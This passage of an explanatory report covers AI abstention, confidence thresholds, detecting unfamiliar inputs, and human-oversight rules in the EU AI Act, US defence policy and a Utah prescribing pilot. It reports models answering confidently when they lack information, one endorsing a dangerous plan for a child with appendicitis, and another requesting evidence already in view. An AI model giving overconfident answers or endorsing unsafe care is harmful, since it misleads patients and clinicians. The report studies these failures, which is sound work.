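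The guarantee also does not cover the subgroup of patients who are not referred. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 patients get a list with one diagnosis and are not referred. On average, up to 50 of the 1,000 lists omit the right answer, and if all 50 belong to those 600 patients, the error rate on answered cases is 8.3%. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a related method that limits this error rate directly. For each threshold, the method calculates a cautious upper limit on the error rate among accepted answers, then picks the most permissive threshold whose limit meets the target. For example, if 5 of 500 accepted calibration answers are wrong, the observed rate is 1%, but a 95% upper limit is about 2.1%.

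Both methods lose their guarantees under distribution shift. At a hospital with sicker patients or a different scanner, a new patient's score is no longer equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, and the real figure could be 90% or 60%. The hospital would have to recalibrate with its own confirmed cases, and do so again after each significant change.

### Inputs unlike the training data

A system that declines to advise when it is unsure also needs to detect when a case is unlike those it learned from. A model's confidence is a poor guide to this. Most classifiers use a decision boundary to separate cases that get different answers, and they report more confidence the farther a case is from that boundary. Varshney and Alemzadeh explain that distance is a sensible measure of confidence where there are many training examples, because the boundary runs through the region where the two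 kinds of case overlap. But where there are no examples, the data don't determine where the boundary lies, so distance from it means very little.

Suppose a model learns to recognise emergencies from adults' resting heart rates, all between 50 and 130 beats a minute, and gives the probability

P(emergency) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(heart rate − 100)/10))

The model assigns a probability of 62% to an adult with a heart rate of 105 beats per minute, and it refers the case because its confidence is low. It assigns 99.3% to a newborn at 150 beats per minute, which is a normal rate for a newborn. Its confidence is higher for this healthy baby than for any adult in its training data, so a referral rule based on confidence would not stop the false alarm.

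A detector for unfamiliar inputs compares the case with the training data, without using the model's answer. The simplest detector checks whether each measurement lies within the range seen in training, which would catch the newborn. It would miss unusual combinations of ordinary values, like the white trailer against a bright sky or the new mixtures of familiar drones that Edwards's decision tree failed on. Measuring the distance to the nearest training cases can catch some of these.

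Another method trains several models on different samples of the data and refers cases where their predictions differ. But if all the models use the same kind of formula, they will make similar wrong predictions for the newborn. Unfamiliar images are even harder to detect, because two pictures can differ in most of their pixels and show the same thing. Developers often compare the features the network has learned to extract instead, but this may miss a new feature that the network never learned to represent.

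Varshney and Alemzadeh advise sending every case with a rare combination of features to a person, however confident the model is. This is sound when such cases are few. But with dozens of measurements per patient, nearly everyone is unusual in some way, so someone has to decide which differences matter.

### How well current models recognise their own errors

*Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 "decision models" on 1,273 questions from American medical licensing exams. These models choose among fixed options and give each one a probability. The table shows what happens if a hospital accepts only answers with a probability of at least 90%.

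| Model | Answers accepted | Coverage | Wrong | Error rate on accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 877 | 69% | 15 | 1.7% |
| Luna Decisions | 979 | 77% | 26 | 2.7% |
| Kev 4B | 199 | 16% | 6 | 3.0% |
| Solar Decide | 1,017 | 80% | 110 | 10.8% |
| Solar Decide Flash | 752 | 59% | 96 | 12.8% |

JEV's probabilities were a very good guide to its errors, since 134 of its 149 errors were among the 396 answers below the threshold. Even Kev 4B, which got almost a third of all the questions wrong, could pick out a small group that it mostly got right. Solar Decide gave its accepted answers an average probability of 98%, about the same as JEV did, but was wrong more than six times as often. The same threshold can be safe with one model and dangerous with another, so a hospital has to measure the error rate for each model it considers.

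A more accurate model can also leave fewer errors than one that declines to answer when it is unsure. If doctors reviewed JEV's 396 uncertain answers and got 10% wrong, about 55 errors would remain in total. GPT-6.1 Sol, the most accurate general language model in the study, answered every question and made 40 errors. However, it did not flag any of those errors as uncertain, so a hospital would ideally want a model that is both highly accurate and able to decline when unsure.

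Exam questions make self-assessment easier, because one of the options is always right. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, removed the correct option from some questions and told five language models that they could abstain. The models still chose a wrong option in 53% to 82% of cases. Instructions that encouraged caution reduced the average from about 70% to 48%. With these instructions, four of the models lost about one percentage point of accuracy on questions that had a right answer. The fifth, Grok 3, improved most but lost more accuracy.

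The same models did better when danger was obvious. In written conversations where a patient had left out important information, they answered too readily in 5% to 36% of cases with signs of an emergency, compared with 73% to 96% of cases without them. Other language models scored the answers, so these figures are less certain than those from the multiple-choice questions. Some failures were still serious. In one case, a user described a five-year-old with clear signs of appendicitis and asked for notes to send the child home with oral antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 endorsed the plan, while Gemini 2.5 Pro refused.

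Several of these models were already old when the study appeared in May 2026, and all have successors. But *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi et al., July 2026) found that leading models rarely abstained even when the researchers hid the question itself. In engineering safety terms, the results suggest that models handle risk better than epistemic uncertainty, since they are fairly good at ranking their answers to answerable questions but much worse at recognising that they lack the information to answer.

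An externally set confidence threshold can work better than letting the model decide when to abstain. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) also removed the right answers from 500 medical questions. GPT-5, by then an older model, abstained on only 19% and answered the other 81% wrongly. But it stated confidence above 80% in fewer than a quarter of these wrong answers. A rule that referred every question on which its confidence was 80% or lower would have let through errors on about 19% of the questions instead of 81%. The rule would also have referred many questions that still had their right answers, because GPT-5's average confidence on those was only 81%.

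Giving a model more ways to express doubt does not necessarily help. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, gave three models the records of 50 synthetic patients with a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the evidence visible. In each of the 200 situations, a model could give a diagnosis, ask for one more piece of evidence, or defer to a clinician. The three models did not all choose the same action in 137 situations. Qwen 3.8 asked for more evidence in half of the situations where all of it was already visible.

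The researchers also tested Qwen with a simpler choice, to diagnose or abstain. It made 137 diagnoses, 32 of them wrong. When it could also ask for evidence, it made 108 diagnoses, 30 of them wrong. The share of cases it diagnosed fell from 69% to 54%, but the error rate among its diagnoses rose from 23% to 28%. Most of the diagnoses Qwen gave up had been correct, so clinicians would have had more work with almost no reduction in errors.

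### Confident errors

Critics of abstention can point to JEV's 15 confident errors, which would reach patients without review. Staff may also assume an answer is safe because the system did not refer it, as some personnel reportedly did when Maven gave no warning before the Minab strike. Confidence can also be a poor guide to accuracy. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on judging an author's age from a text, and for five of them stated confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or higher for wrong answers. In such a task, referring the least confident answers would fail to send reviewers the ones most likely to be wrong.

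Judging age from writing style is very different from making a medical decision, and other results are more favourable. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) found that refusing low-confidence cases often halved the error rate on scientific and biomedical claims. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) found that the stated confidence of three Claude models matched their accuracy better than JEV's probabilities did. Defenders of these systems can reply that 15 unreviewed errors are far better than 149. This is a good reply if the hospital has measured the 15 on its own cases, separately for each department. *Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026) found that the reliability of models' uncertainty varies with the medical specialty and the type of question.

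Checking a random sample of accepted answers would keep the measured error rate up to date, but would protect few patients from wrong answers. Checking 5% of JEV's 877 accepted answers would find, on average, fewer than one of the 15 errors.

### Too many referrals

JEV's threshold sends 31% of cases to people. At a hospital with 1,000 cases a day, reviewing these at ten minutes each would take about 52 hours of work daily. Staff under such pressure may start to approve cases without much thought, or ask for a lower threshold.

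A hospital can instead decide how many cases its staff can review properly and refer only that many, starting with the least certain. In the worked example, the first 100 referrals contained 30 errors and the next 100 only 15, so a small number of referrals can bring much of the benefit. Similarly, in the Swedish screening trial, a second radiologist read only the examinations that the software scored as riskiest.

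A fixed quota on referrals fails when conditions change suddenly. If a new scanner makes most images look unfamiliar, the share of cases the system tries to refer may jump from 5% to 60% overnight, and the quota would force it to answer cases it should decline. The jump is at least a useful warning that something has changed.

Small changes in probability can also matter near the threshold. When Freyer and colleagues repeated the test, JEV gave its chosen answer exactly the same probability in every run for only 45% of the questions. The changes averaged about 1.5 percentage points, but a case at 89% in one run and 91% in the next would go to a doctor only the first time.

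Referral is harder still in war. Johnson (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence Systems*, notes that doctors often have time to seek further opinions before treatment, while tactical decisions combine very short deadlines with extremely small margins for error. Johnson and colleagues conclude that weapons decisions may need more automation when time is short. But an attack that leaves little time may also be unlike anything in the training data, and the monitoring layer would then hand control to operators who have too little time to act. The design was meant for missile defence but is better suited to a hospital. For missile defence, it would need a fallback that works without people.

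### A monitor with the same blind spots

Johnson's diagram shows a single set of sensors, so the monitoring layer is not a fully independent barrier. A model's review of its own answers is not fully independent either. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) had small language models check their answers and used the result to choose which 20% of questions to decline. On a school science test, this reduced one model's error rate on the remaining questions from 37% to 27%. The check helped less on a test built around popular misconceptions, since a model that has learned a misconception is likely to approve it on review. The error rate there fell only from 44% to 40%, and a simpler measure of confidence did better without a second check.

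Developers can reply that a monitor need not share the system's data or design. In the later physician trial, ratings from three other language models helped doctors recognise ChatGPT's errors. A monitor could also use a separate sensor or a hand-written rule. Developers can test whether two monitors miss the same errors by collecting errors that the first one missed and counting how many the second one catches.

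## The EU AI Act's human oversight rule

People who review a system's advice are monitors too, and European law will soon require such reviewers for many high-consequence systems. The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, regulates each use of AI according to its risk. Article 14 requires the makers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already enforce similar but less specific requirements, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025).

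### Which systems the Act covers

The European Commission's *Article 6* page sets out two ways a system can become high-risk. One applies when the system is a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU law already requires an independent body to assess. The Commission's *AI Act* overview gives robot-assisted surgery as an example. Sepsis alerts and mammogram software would qualify wherever medical device law requires such an assessment.

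A system is also high-risk if it serves a purpose on the list reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*. The list includes emergency patient triage, the ranking of emergency calls, the safety of road traffic and electricity supply, and software that helps police, asylum officials or judges assess people and evidence. A listed system is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only prepares material for a person's assessment, but a system that profiles people is never exempt.

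Providers, the Act's word for makers, decide for themselves whether the exemption applies, though they must document and register their decision. They could easily misjudge this, because preparatory work can determine the final decision. In the Chinese ship episode, a chatbot only prepared an assessment, but the military began an operation because of it.

The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* explains that high-risk status also depends on the purpose the provider specifies. A recent amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), ties the term "safety component" more closely to that purpose and excludes AI intended solely for functions such as user assistance, efficiency or convenience. Staff may still come to depend on such a function for safety, even if the provider did not intend this.

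The Act's largest gap is its deliberate exclusion of systems that organisations supply or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", as quoted by the legal site Verfassungsblog. European forces could therefore use a system like Patriot or Maven without complying with Article 14. Software that nominates targets is exempt, even though the Act regulates software that filters job applications. Lawmakers excluded these systems because the EU treaties treat national security and defence separately and because military activity is subject to public international law, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*. The exclusion's boundary is uncertain because, as Verfassungsblog points out, national security is hard to separate from public security, which includes much police work.

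Aircraft and road vehicles come under their own EU safety laws, which will include corresponding requirements later. The 2026 amendment put machinery under the same arrangement.

### What an overseer must be able to do

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as amended in July 2026. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits well enough to notice malfunctions, and to interpret its output correctly. They must be free not to use the system, and able to override or reverse its output. They must also be able to stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to "a safe state". The oversight measures must suit the system's risk, autonomy and context of use.

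Article 14 does not specify how much time an overseer needs. A crew with an override button and one minute to decide, like the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, might satisfy the article's wording but have little control. The safe state can also be hard to identify, as the Cruise car's attempt to pull over showed.

Article 14 names automation bias and requires providers to enable overseers "to remain aware" of it, especially when the system gives information or recommendations for human decisions. Awareness is probably a weak protection, since wrong advice seems to have misled even the trained physicians in the Pakistani trial.

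A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd by comparing it with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The South Wales Police figures show why this could help. If one reviewer wrongly confirmed 5% of the 2,451 false matches, that would be about 123 mistakes, whereas two reviewers who made independent errors would both confirm only about 6. But if the second reviewer saw the first one's decisions and accepted half of the mistakes, both would confirm about 61 false matches. A second reviewer would also reject some true matches. If each reviewer independently recognised 90% of the 234 true matches, one reviewer would confirm about 211 and a pair about 190.

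The Act allows an exception to the two-person check in policing, migration, border control and asylum if EU or national law treats the check as disproportionate. In these areas, a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

### Separate duties for makers and users

Providers must build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the organisation that uses it (the "deployer" in the Act), or do both. The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the deployer's own duties. A deployer must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if there is reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or rights. It must also report serious incidents and tell people when a system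 on the list helps to make decisions about them.

According to RTR, an Austrian regulator, providers supply the tools for oversight and deployers assign the people. For a sepsis alert, the provider would have to tell staff that scores are unreliable before a blood count is available, and the hospital would have to choose nurses who can act on that warning. Neither can show alone that the arrangement works, because the provider does not control how many patients each nurse has and the hospital cannot redesign the display.

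### Deadlines in 2027 and 2028

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for purposes on the list and a year later for regulated products. The Commission proposed a delay in 2025, and Parliament and the Council approved one in June 2026. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* by the law firm White & Case. The duties will now start on 2 December 2027 for purposes on the list and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

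Many older systems will be exempt for longer. A provider that lawfully sold even one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The exemption spares hospitals from replacing working equipment, but it also gives providers a reason to postpone improvements that would bring a system under the Act.

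The European Parliament and Council justified the delay mainly on the grounds that technical standards and national authorities were not ready on time. Standards matter because a provider that follows an officially recognised one can presume that it complies with the corresponding part of the Act. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026. By then they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

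Germany's standards institute, DIN, published a draft standard on human oversight on 7 August 2026 as part 3 of its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and invited public comments until 7 October. The draft divides oversight into continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and review after the event. It also has sections on the time people need to react, cases where they cannot intervene in real time, and keeping the reviewers of biometric matches independent. Two other sections cover awareness of automation bias and testing for it. Testing would go beyond the wording of Article 14, though the final standard may differ. Spain's AI supervisory agency has published interim guidance, AESIA (2025), which it plans to revise as the standards develop.

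### Reasons to require a person

If the law requires a deployer to assign oversight to someone with real authority, investigators have a person to question, which matters because a machine cannot lose its licence or explain to a court why it ignored a warning. The organisation must also show how it prepared that person. Investigators can then check the answers against the logs.

Overseers can also catch errors. Officials stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship, and hotline workers in Allegheny County investigated many families whose scores were falsely low. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, recommends oversight to deal with misuse and unintended uses, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*. Voluntary oversight may not be enough, because reviewers cost money every day and the errors they prevent are hard to see. A hospital also can't easily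 add a stop function to software designed without one.

People affected by a decision also need someone who can listen to them. A family may know a record belongs to somebody else, or that a parent has recovered from an illness, and a human reviewer can take this into account even if the system has no field for it. Article 14 does not create a right of appeal. The EU's data protection law gives people a right to human intervention in some decisions a machine makes alone, but that right is of little use if the person who hears the appeal repeats the machine's answer.

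### Green's objection

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, a researcher on government algorithms, examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight. Green found that these policies rely on people to oversee algorithms effectively, although the evidence suggests that people often cannot. The experiments on overreliance among nurses and physicians are further evidence of this.

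Green's second claim is that ineffective oversight can itself do harm by making a faulty system acceptable. Suppose an agency wants to use a tool that is wrong in 10% of cases. Without a reviewer, the agency might have to abandon it. With a reviewer who corrects a fifth of the errors, 8% of the decisions are still wrong, but the agency can now assure the public that a person makes every decision, which removes much of the opposition.

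It can also shift the blame. When one of the remaining errors hurts somebody, the vendor can say it told customers to review every output, and the agency can say its employee was free to refuse. Responsibility then falls on the person who had the least influence over the design, the workload and the decision to buy the tool. The Gettysburg case shows how this might happen. The US Navy held the captain responsible for shooting down an American jet, although the crew did not know that the ship's identification system was malfunctioning. The captain may have deserved criticism, and the Navy did pay to correct the software. But an organisation has less reason to make such repairs if it can close a case by blaming an operator.

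### Replies to Green

The Allegheny hotline workers are a partial counterexample to Green's first claim, because they had information independent of the tool and often resisted its wrong scores. A rule that required overseers to have such information would be stronger than one that required only a human overseer.

Defenders of the Act can also point to its other safeguards. High-risk systems must meet separate requirements on matters such as accuracy and data, and human oversight under Article 14 is meant particularly for risks that remain afterwards. A provider cannot lawfully excuse an inaccurate system by adding a reviewer. This answers much of the worry that oversight legitimises bad tools, provided that authorities enforce the other requirements. For most purposes on the list, however, the provider assesses its own compliance, and independent bodies assess only biometric systems.

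The deployer's duties also make it harder to shift blame. A hospital that gave an overseer 200 alerts to check in an hour would fail to provide the "necessary support", so the overseer's mistake would also be the hospital's. But someone would have to prove that the support was inadequate, and the Act sets no limit on cases per hour. The European Data Protection Supervisor's TechDispatch (2025) recommends sufficient time for review and fair working conditions, and questions the assumption that human operators can do the task.

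A faulty system with no overseer is worse than one with a mediocre overseer, unless the overseer mostly changes correct outputs to wrong ones, so abolishing the requirement would not solve the problem Green raises. Green instead proposes moving the main responsibility from individual overseers to institutions. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the justification before the agency could adopt the system.

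This rightly puts the burden of proof on the people who choose the system, but it is expensive. A small town may be unable to run experiments on its staff. Shared tests of widely used products would reduce the cost, though each agency would still need to check that its staff and workload resembled those in the test. A public review can also approve a bad tool if few people understand the evidence.

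### What evidence would look like

Green's demand for evidence is compatible with Article 14, which requires that people can "effectively" oversee a system. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* explains that traditional compliance tests cannot easily address such a requirement. An inspector can quickly confirm that a stop button exists, but finding out whether people press it at the right moment takes an experiment.

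A useful test would mix right and wrong outputs, as Joint Activity Testing does, and count two things. Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, c the share of wrong outputs that the overseer corrects, and o the share of correct outputs that the overseer makes wrong. Oversight reduces the number of errors only if

e × c > (1 − e) × o

The table applies this to two versions of an imaginary system across 1,000 cases. In both versions, the overseer corrects 60% of wrong outputs and wrongly changes 2% of correct ones.

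| | Wrong outputs | Corrected | Correct outputs spoiled | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older version | 50 | 30 | 19 | 39 |
| Newer version | 20 | 12 | 20 | 28 |

The overseer removes 11 errors from the older version but adds 8 to the newer one. Deployers would therefore need new evidence after a major update, even if the update was an improvement. The overseer might still be worth keeping with the newer version if the errors they corrected were much more harmful than those they added, so testers should also record how serious each error was.

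Overseers who know they are in a test may be more alert than usual, especially if the test contains many errors. A deployer could get a more realistic result by occasionally inserting known errors into everyday work, with a safeguard to stop them from reaching a patient or applicant. If overseers caught 90 of 100 such errors, the 95% confidence interval for their true detection rate would be about 82% to 95%. The inserted errors would have to resemble the system's own mistakes, which are often harder to spot than invented ones.

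### Judgement over the use of force

The AI Act does not bind the American military, whose own rule is less specific about the overseer and more specific about approval of the weapon. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each target. A commander may exercise judgment by deciding where, when and for how long to switch on a weapon that then selects its own targets.

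The directive also requires realistic testing, controls that trained operators can readily understand, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Some operator-supervised weapons are exempt from this review, including those that defend bases against attacks too fast or too large for people to handle individually. Patriot's automatic mode has a similar purpose. The update the president ordered in June 2026 would supersede these terms.

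The flexible wording can be defended on practical grounds, since a person who had to approve every shot could not stop a large missile attack. But "appropriate" can describe almost any arrangement. And because the directive concerns weapons, it would not by itself have ensured a better check of the Maven target list before the Minab strike.

Exercises could provide evidence that operators use their own judgement. Testers would include friendly aircraft that the software had mislabelled as missiles, without telling the crew how many or when, and would cut communications in some runs. They would count how many friendly aircraft the crew spared and how many real missiles it stopped in time. They would need both numbers because a crew that never fired would spare every aircraft. For a weapon that selects its own targets, testers would instead need to examine the commander's decision to activate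 it, for example by checking whether commanders refuse when civilian aircraft are likely to enter the area.

### Utah's staged prescriptions

Utah is testing human oversight that loosens as the AI system treats more patients. On 5 October 2026 the state began a pilot in which a system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription before it takes effect for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

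One advantage of this design is that supervision is close when the state knows least about the system. The narrow list also limits the harm a wrong choice can do, and doctors don't have to spend years checking outputs that are nearly always right, a job in which people tend to lose concentration. Reviewing decisions afterwards suits acne better than sepsis, because a doctor can usually change an unsuitable cream before it does lasting damage.

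The numbers are small, however. If the first 100 patients had no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. After 500 patients without one, the limit falls to about 0.6%. A weekly sample also finds new faults slowly. Suppose the system writes 500 prescriptions a week, an update makes 2% of them wrong, and a physician checks 20. The chance that the sample contains a wrong prescription is

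1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33%

Finding an error would take three weeks on average, by which time about 30 patients would have received a wrong prescription. If the physician recognised only half of the errors in the sample, it would take about six weeks.

A high approval rate among the first 100 patients could mean either that the system was right or that the physician approved everything, so it would not show that the oversight worked. Better evidence would come from having a second physician assess some of the same patients without seeing the AI's choice, and from including a few deliberately unsuitable prescriptions to check whether the reviewer stops them. Following up with patients would reveal errors both physicians missed, such as an allergy nobody asked about. The state could then make each step depend on these results as well as on the number of patients, and return to full approval after a serious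 error or a major software change.
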